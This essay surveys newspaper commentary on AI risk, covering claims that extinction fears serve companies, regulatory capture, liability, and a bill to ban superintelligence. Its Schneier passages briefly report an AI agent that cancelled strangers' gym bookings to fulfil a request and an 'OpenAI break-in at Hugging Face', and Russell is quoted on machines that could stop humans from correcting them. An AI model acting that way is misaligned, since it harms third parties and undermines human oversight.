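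Malik (2024) made the charge against the companies most directly, in the Observer of 10 March 2024. *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* opens with *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel, in which men can carry enough atomic energy in a handbag to wreck half a city. A world war follows, and peace comes only when an unelected world government takes charge. King Egbert of England remarks that the governed "will show their consent by silence". Malik argued that Wells feared the common voter as much as the bomb, and that the bomb gave him a reason to take power away from the voter.

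Malik saw the same thing happening at OpenAI. Its founders had said in 2015 that they wanted many people to have AI, because a villain would gain more from it if only a few did. When the company released ChatGPT, it kept the model's workings secret, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, defended this by saying that malicious people could otherwise do great harm. After Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission, the company published old emails in reply. In one, Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become "less open" as AI developed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk answered "Yup." Malik concluded that fear had become a pretext for "creating a shield from scrutiny".

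Malik gave the name "Egbert manoeuvre" to the general tactic of insisting that a technology is so dangerous that it must be beyond democratic pressure and under the control of a select few. He had objected to something similar six years earlier. *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence* (Malik, 2018) discussed a report by 26 researchers on malicious uses of AI, which included a scenario in which a cleaning robot blows up a finance minister. Malik replied that if a bot could get that close with a bomb, so could a person, and the problem was poor security. He was worried by the report's suggestion that certain research findings should go only to selected people and institutions, and asked whether that might lead to "a form of dystopia" too. The report dealt with ordinary crime and terrorism, and he described the researchers as coming from universities, think tanks and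 campaigning organisations, so he distrusted secrecy before he connected it with extinction or company profits.

The emails show that OpenAI's leaders planned to be secretive long before ChatGPT, but they don't show that the fear was a pretext. In the lines Malik quotes, Sutskever gives Musk no reason for the secrecy, and someone who sincerely feared misuse would have made the same plan.

Malik also conflates keeping a dangerous method from the general public with letting the people who hold it escape oversight. A government could, for example, let inspectors see everything inside an AI company while forbidding the company to publish its models. Malik might well object to that arrangement, though Egbert would object more strongly.

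### Whether extinction stories distract the public

Malik wrote in June 2023 that "fantasy fears" help hide the harms AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a catastrophe. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

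The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group considered more likely than extinction. One result fits Malik's view: in the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment found no such drop.

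This is good evidence against the idea that extinction stories crowd other worries out of readers' heads, at least after one sitting. Readers' heads may not be the main place to look, however. An editor has a limited number of pages and a minister has a limited number of hours, and the experiments didn't measure how either of them spends those. Swoboda and colleagues, who examined the distraction argument as philosophers, found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the surge of investment in AI. They thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT had caused both the investment and the talk. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.)

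In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public action, whereas people became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. That makes extinction a weak distraction, but companies could still find it convenient to talk about because few people organise against it.

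### What the companies' leaders say

Leaders of technology companies would have reason to encourage fear of extinction if it protected their companies, but most of those at the largest firms discouraged it, with Musk the main exception. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for training AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

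The warnings came mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the specialised companies Malik had in mind, but even their record doesn't fit his argument very well. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when he had a hugely successful product to sell, he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct. A cynic can reply that he no longer needed the fear by then, because it had already attracted money and staff to a new laboratory. That is possible, but the theory is then being used to explain both the warnings and their disappearance.

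OpenAI's response to regulation is better evidence for Malik. In 2024 it joined Google and Meta in opposing California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules on the most powerful models. Opposing such a law after publicly acknowledging the danger invites the suspicion that OpenAI wanted a reputation for caution without outside inspection.

Malik asked in 2023 why people who believed their products were so dangerous kept spending billions on them, and compared them to an addict pleading for enforced rehab. Jacob Coxon's resignation suggests a less mocking answer. Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". He said they cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. People in such a race may fear what they are building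 and still think it would be worse for a rival to build it first.

Coxon also denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", Huamani reported. His denial alone is weak evidence, but he also told Axios that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. If so, he gave up a good deal of money to speak out. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger's reply is unlikely to have been marketing, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

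*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) records that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building. This is weaker evidence of motive, because Amodei gave up very little by agreeing. Coxon and Hubinger show that some of the fear inside the companies is sincere, but their employers could be using it just as easily as they could invented fear.

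### The charge of regulatory capture

In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2026) works out in detail how AI companies might use the fear of extinction. Customers can easily switch chatbots, he writes, and when Anthropic released a major update, OpenAI's best customers moved to it virtually overnight. If a company stopped spending on new models and started collecting its profits, a rival would immediately overtake it. The companies could escape this by agreeing not to compete, but antitrust law forbids that, and Chinese models that people can run on their own computers are only about four months behind. Doctorow argues that if the government accepted that superintelligence threatened humanity, it would have to let the American companies stop competing, and they could get the Chinese models banned as well.

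Others have reached similar conclusions. O'Sullivan wrote in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that technology's "prophets" present themselves as the only people who can keep us safe from what they are making, which is very close to the Egbert manoeuvre. In *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), Duncan, a software engineer, accuses a handful of companies of using fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws for the leading laboratories, including outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the rules written for its own benefit.

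This argument is different from Malik's, and better. Malik said that fear keeps outsiders from looking at the companies, but the law Amodei proposes would put government evaluators in their offices, so if he means it, it is a poor example of Malik's point. The same law could, however, protect the companies from competition. A firm worth more than a trillion dollars can pay for audits that would ruin a small one, and a compulsory delay between models would spare all the leading firms some of the spending that Doctorow describes.

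The last step of Doctorow's argument is the weak one, because a government that takes the danger seriously doesn't have to exempt anyone from antitrust law. It could limit how fast all the companies train new models and still prosecute them for fixing prices. Whether the companies gain depends on how legislators draft the rules, so there is good reason to read the drafts closely and to be suspicious of any exemption the companies ask for.

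### When a useful claim is also true

Even if Doctorow is right about the companies' interests, that doesn't show that AI is safe. Flood insurers profit from people's fear of floods, but that doesn't make floods any less likely. To find out whether a machine could escape human control, one has to study the machines and the methods for controlling them, not the companies' finances.

Besides questioning the companies' motives, Malik thought extinction a fantasy because the machines were nowhere near capable enough. That second argument gives his case against the companies much of its force, since a false alarm that benefits the person raising it looks like a trick. But if the machines are becoming dangerous, the companies' behaviour looks worse in a different way, because they are profiting from a risk they impose on everybody else.

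Fear of extinction can be a reason to attack the companies. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Émile Torres (2026) calls the technologies extremely dangerous and condemns the companies for deploying them without the public's consent. Even Doctorow, who considers worry about intelligent machines "at best a distraction", admits in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* that there are "kindred spirits" among the people who have it.

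Motive matters when people ask to be believed on trust, as the signatories of the extinction statement did, so Altman's signature should carry less weight. Motive is hardly a reason to doubt Coxon, who lost money by speaking, and it is no reason to doubt an argument whose steps anyone can check.

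## Columnists and guest writers who call for action

Malik and Doctorow both suspect that fear of AI protects the companies that make it. Other contributors to the two papers want governments to restrain those companies, some mainly because they fear that people will lose control of AI systems, and others because they fear the people who own the systems. The writers discussed here are guest writers rather than staff columnists, and most were promoting a book or campaign.

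### Writers who fear losing control

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put the case for a pause in the Observer on 2 April 2023. Illing, who interviewed him for a podcast, names him among the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter, which had asked for six months. Russell's article explained why so many researchers had signed, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023). He argued that governments must step in if the big technology firms refused to see the risks. (Russell directs the centre.)

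In evidence to the US Senate that July, Russell (2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*) described the problem he had worked on for a decade as how to "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". Most safety rules tolerate an occasional failure, because people can repair the damage and improve the rule, but "forever" allows no failures, and Russell is worried about machines that could stop people from making repairs. If he is right, a six-month pause could only be a start, and a voluntary one was never likely to hold among competing companies. None of the leading laboratories stopped, so his appeal to governments has held up better than the letter.

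Bruce Schneier, a security specialist who teaches public policy at Harvard and the University of Toronto, worries about machines that are not especially powerful. *Essays Tagged "Guardian"* lists nine pieces that he published in the newspaper between July and November 2026, most with a co-author. In two of them, on 21 and 28 July, he and Barath Raghavan compared AI agents to genies, which grant wishes too literally. If you ask a friend for coffee, they wrote, the friend won't bring you a bag of raw beans or snatch a stranger's cup, although you never ruled out either. They proposed a test, the "Genie coefficient", to measure the gap between what people ask an AI to do and what they assume without saying. Existing benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do.

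OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was their main example in the second piece, but their point also applies to less dramatic cases. In September they described an agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's bookings. Nobody would call that agent superintelligent, but it still cost people their places. The proposal's weakness is that a bad score doesn't stop a release by itself. Somebody has to decide which scores are too bad for release and have the power to enforce that decision, so the test would be a tool for a regulator and couldn't replace one.

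Bernie Sanders, the senator from Vermont, fears both AI and the people who own it. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, published in the Guardian on 2 December 2025, he asked eight sets of questions, starting with whether a handful of billionaires should shape the future without democratic oversight and ending with whether humans could lose control of the planet. Geoffrey Hinton had told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than people. Sanders left the answers to later recommendations to Congress.

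He was most specific about jobs. His own report had found that AI and robots could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, including those of 40% of registered nurses and 89% of fast-food workers. Nobody can forecast the next ten years that precisely. He also relied on predictions by the industry's own leaders, quoting Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Dario Amodei, to show how powerful it would become. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman had withdrawn their warnings of mass unemployment as they prepared to sell shares. The withdrawal is as poor a guide to future employment as the warnings were, because both men had a commercial interest each time.

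### Writers who fear the owners

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist whose phrase about the mimic Malik borrowed, wrote about Sam Altman's honesty in the Guardian on 3 August 2024. Lee (2024), in *Sam Altman and generative AI can't be trusted, says leading expert*, reported that Marcus accused Altman of repeatedly misleading the public about his financial stake in OpenAI and questioned whether he meant his calls for regulation. OpenAI's opposition to California's safety bill that year supports Marcus's doubt about those calls.

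Marcus once ran Uber's AI laboratory, so he knows the business from inside. His book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, was due out six weeks later. Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, quotes his complaint in the book that AI companies expect citizens to absorb the damage from their products "without them paying a nickel". Other people can check a claim about somebody's shareholdings, so the book is not much of a reason to dismiss it, even though it gave Marcus an incentive to pick a fight with a famous man.

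Nathan Sanders writes regularly with Schneier. Their book, *Rewiring Democracy*, which they mention in their Guardian pieces, treats the concentration of power and wealth among the technology's owners as the most urgent risk from AI. In their March 2026 piece, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) attacked President Trump's order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. They wanted AI companies to bear the costs they impose on others, including lost jobs and damage to journalism and education (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

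They next criticised an ally, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed in the New York Times that the government take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so that the public would get votes on their boards and a share of their profits. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, published on 8 June, replied that a government with half the shares would want them to rise, and so would have a reason to weaken any rule that reduced profits, whether it protected workers, users or competitors. They pointed to Norway, whose state fund owns large stakes in oil companies and has not turned them green. But Norway also produces a lot of oil itself, so it would have been tempted to go slowly on climate policy even without the shares.

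David Sacks, who usually takes the industry's side, made a similar objection. He told conservatives that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. But Fortune reports that he could "almost" support the senator's plan as a tax on the stupidity of chief executives who had frightened the public.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier would rather tax the companies, perhaps through their electricity use, and have governments build their own AI models. These models, which they call an "AI Public Option", would set a baseline that private firms would have to match to win business. Their example is Apertus, which Swiss public servants and university researchers built with properly licensed data. They admit that it doesn't seriously compete with the best American models on performance. It might win over a hospital or a ministry that needs to know how its software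 works, but not the customers OpenAI is afraid of losing, who simply want the most capable model.

In August the two writers went further, arguing on Schneier on Security and in the Guardian that the US should nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if they failed in the markets. Congress would oversee the research as it does that of national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water utilities. The proposal fits what they had said in June, though it looks like a reversal, because a government that takes over a bankrupt company has no share price to defend. The writers would put researchers on civil-service pay and let the dissatisfied leave. That would work only if the rest of the industry had collapsed too, because otherwise the best researchers would move to private laboratories that were still hiring.

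Several readers of Schneier's blog wrote that they didn't trust the current American government to run AI for the public good, and one expected "authoritarian control". The essay offers only Congress as a safeguard, and one reader trusted Congress no more than the president. Investors' enthusiasm for Anthropic's shares in November has postponed the question of whether the government should run AI.

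Cory Doctorow starts with employers in his Guardian piece, *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage* (2026). It appeared on 18 January and repeats passages from a lecture he had posted the month before, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025). The lecture takes the term "centaur" from automation theory, where it means a person helped by a machine. A "reverse centaur" is a person who serves as the machine's helper, like an Amazon driver whose van has cameras to watch his eyes. Doctorow imagines a salesman telling a hospital to fire nine-tenths of its radiologists, save $20 million a year and pay half of that to the AI company. The remaining radiologists would check the software's diagnoses at high speed and take the blame when it missed a tumour. Blaming them for the software's mistakes is the reverse of what Malik complained about, which was people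 blaming machines for human decisions.

Many artists want a new copyright that would let them charge companies for training AI on their work. Doctorow, a novelist who would presumably gain from one, thinks the few publishers, studios and record labels that dominate the market would make artists sign it away. He would rather restore sectoral bargaining, in which all the workers in an industry negotiate one contract with all its employers. American law has barred most workers from doing this since the late 1940s, but Hollywood's writers can, and their strike beat the studios. He also defends the US Copyright Office's position that nobody can own the copyright in AI-generated work, because it means a studio has to pay people if it wants to own what it sells.

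Doctorow's whole case assumes that AI can't do the jobs its makers say it can. The AI researcher Daniel Miessler, in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, loved the reverse centaur idea but thought that Doctorow was wrong about what AI can do and that this made his advice harmful. Of the remedies, bargaining rights lose some of their force as AI improves, because a strike threatens only an employer who needs the strikers. The copyright rule would hold up better, since a studio would need human authors however good AI became, but it wouldn't help radiologists.

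Doctorow's book on the subject came out in June 2026. Lawfare's *Cory Doctorow* describes him as an adviser to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns on digital rights.

### Making the companies pay

People who fear AI itself and people who fear the companies that own it could both support a law that made companies pay for the damage they cause. American courts have begun to consider this kind of liability. Schneier's *Essays in the Category "AI and Large Language Models"* includes the opening of an article about Character.AI, whose chatbot had talked for months with a fourteen-year-old boy who then killed himself. When his mother sued, the company argued that product-liability law could not apply because its chatbot was a service, not a product. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this argument.

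Liability works well in a case like that one, where the victim is identifiable and the company can afford to pay. It is a weaker deterrent against larger disasters, because no company can pay out more than it owns, and human extinction would leave no one to bring or face a lawsuit. Someone with Russell's fears would want an inspector to examine the model before its release. A tax on electricity raises money, but it doesn't encourage safety, because careful and reckless laboratories pay the same rate.

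Critics of the AI companies disagree about data centres. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, Bernie Sanders says he has introduced a bill to pause their construction across the US. Nathan Sanders and Schneier wrote in the Guardian on 9 July 2026 that communities were right to ask whether data centres were worth the cost, but worried that the argument was distracting from the larger problem of the companies' power. They have a point, since a pause would also protect any company that had already built what it needed.

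### Open models

These writers disagree most sharply over whether laboratories should publish their models for anyone to run. Doctorow expects a crash and hopes that open models will survive it. He means models that transcribe recordings, describe pictures and run on a laptop, and few people think these will end the world. Nathan Sanders and Schneier want nationalized laboratories in which even "the most important AI models" could become open and transparent.

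Anyone who fears losing control of AI will want the most important models kept private. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own computers, it can turn the model off, but it can't recall copies that thousands of strangers have downloaded. The two sides could still agree on some kinds of openness. For example, a public laboratory could publish its training data and test results and let independent researchers study the model on its premises. That would satisfy someone who wants to know what the model does, but not someone who wants no government or company to be able to take it away.

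### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders answered the last of his Guardian questions by announcing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Greg Casar, a Texas congressman. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office. It would also direct the US to seek international agreements to the same effect. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that a British bill had the same aim. Sanders and Casar were still campaigning in December, when safety experts warned that Amodei's rival plan would allow dangerous progress to continue, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

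Russell would probably like the pause. It would make compulsory what the 2023 letter only requested, and it would last until rules were in place rather than for six months. The permanent ban is more awkward for him because he has spent years looking for a way to keep control of machines more powerful than people, and the ban would forbid those machines even if he found one.

Schneier and Raghavan could offer the regulator their test as one way to decide when the pause should end. They might add that the ban alone would have prevented none of their examples. Whether the pause would have prevented them depends on how Congress defines "advanced". Marcus would no longer need to wonder whether Altman was sincere, because a compulsory rule binds executives whether or not they are sincere.

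Nathan Sanders and Schneier have more reason to hesitate. In August they called artificial general intelligence a "fanciful and anti-social goal", so a ban on something still more powerful would protect people from something the two writers don't expect, and would leave the companies owning everything they already have. But their doubt is a risky basis for policy. Also in August, Schneier and Kasra Rafi wrote in the Guardian that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", and by the end of October OpenAI's models had proved two famous conjectures. The pause is closer to what Sanders and Schneier propose, since they want the public to limit training according to its costs and benefits. But unless the bill exempted public laboratories, it would also stop their public option from catching up.

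Doctorow would think the ban useless. He said in his lecture that no company has told investors it will make money by turning people into paper clips, so forbidding it "won't cost them a dime in investment capital". He has since argued that a pause would be worse than useless, because it would rescue the companies from ruinous competition.

Doctorow's lecture gives a reason to doubt this. He explained that investors pay far more for a company they expect to grow, citing $36 for each dollar that Amazon brings in, against $10 for Target. A company that fell from the higher rate to the lower would lose about 72% of its value even if it brought in as much money as before. If a pause persuaded investors that the AI companies had stopped growing, it might burst the bubble, as Doctorow wants, even while saving the companies a lot of money on training. The outcome would depend on how much of the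 share price was a bet on future models.

So the pause could attract people who would never vote for the ban. There are already signs of such an alliance. Common Dreams reported that JB Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, had cited AI insiders' warnings when he criticised lawmakers for failing to act. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* leaves open whether the alliance can hold, because some of the industry's opponents dismiss talk of extinction as hype, while some safety advocates think that campaigners against data centres greatly exaggerate how much water the centres use. The alliance would probably be hardest to hold together when the regulator wrote the rules, because Russell's sympathisers would want proof that people could control the next model, while the others would still want to know who would own it.
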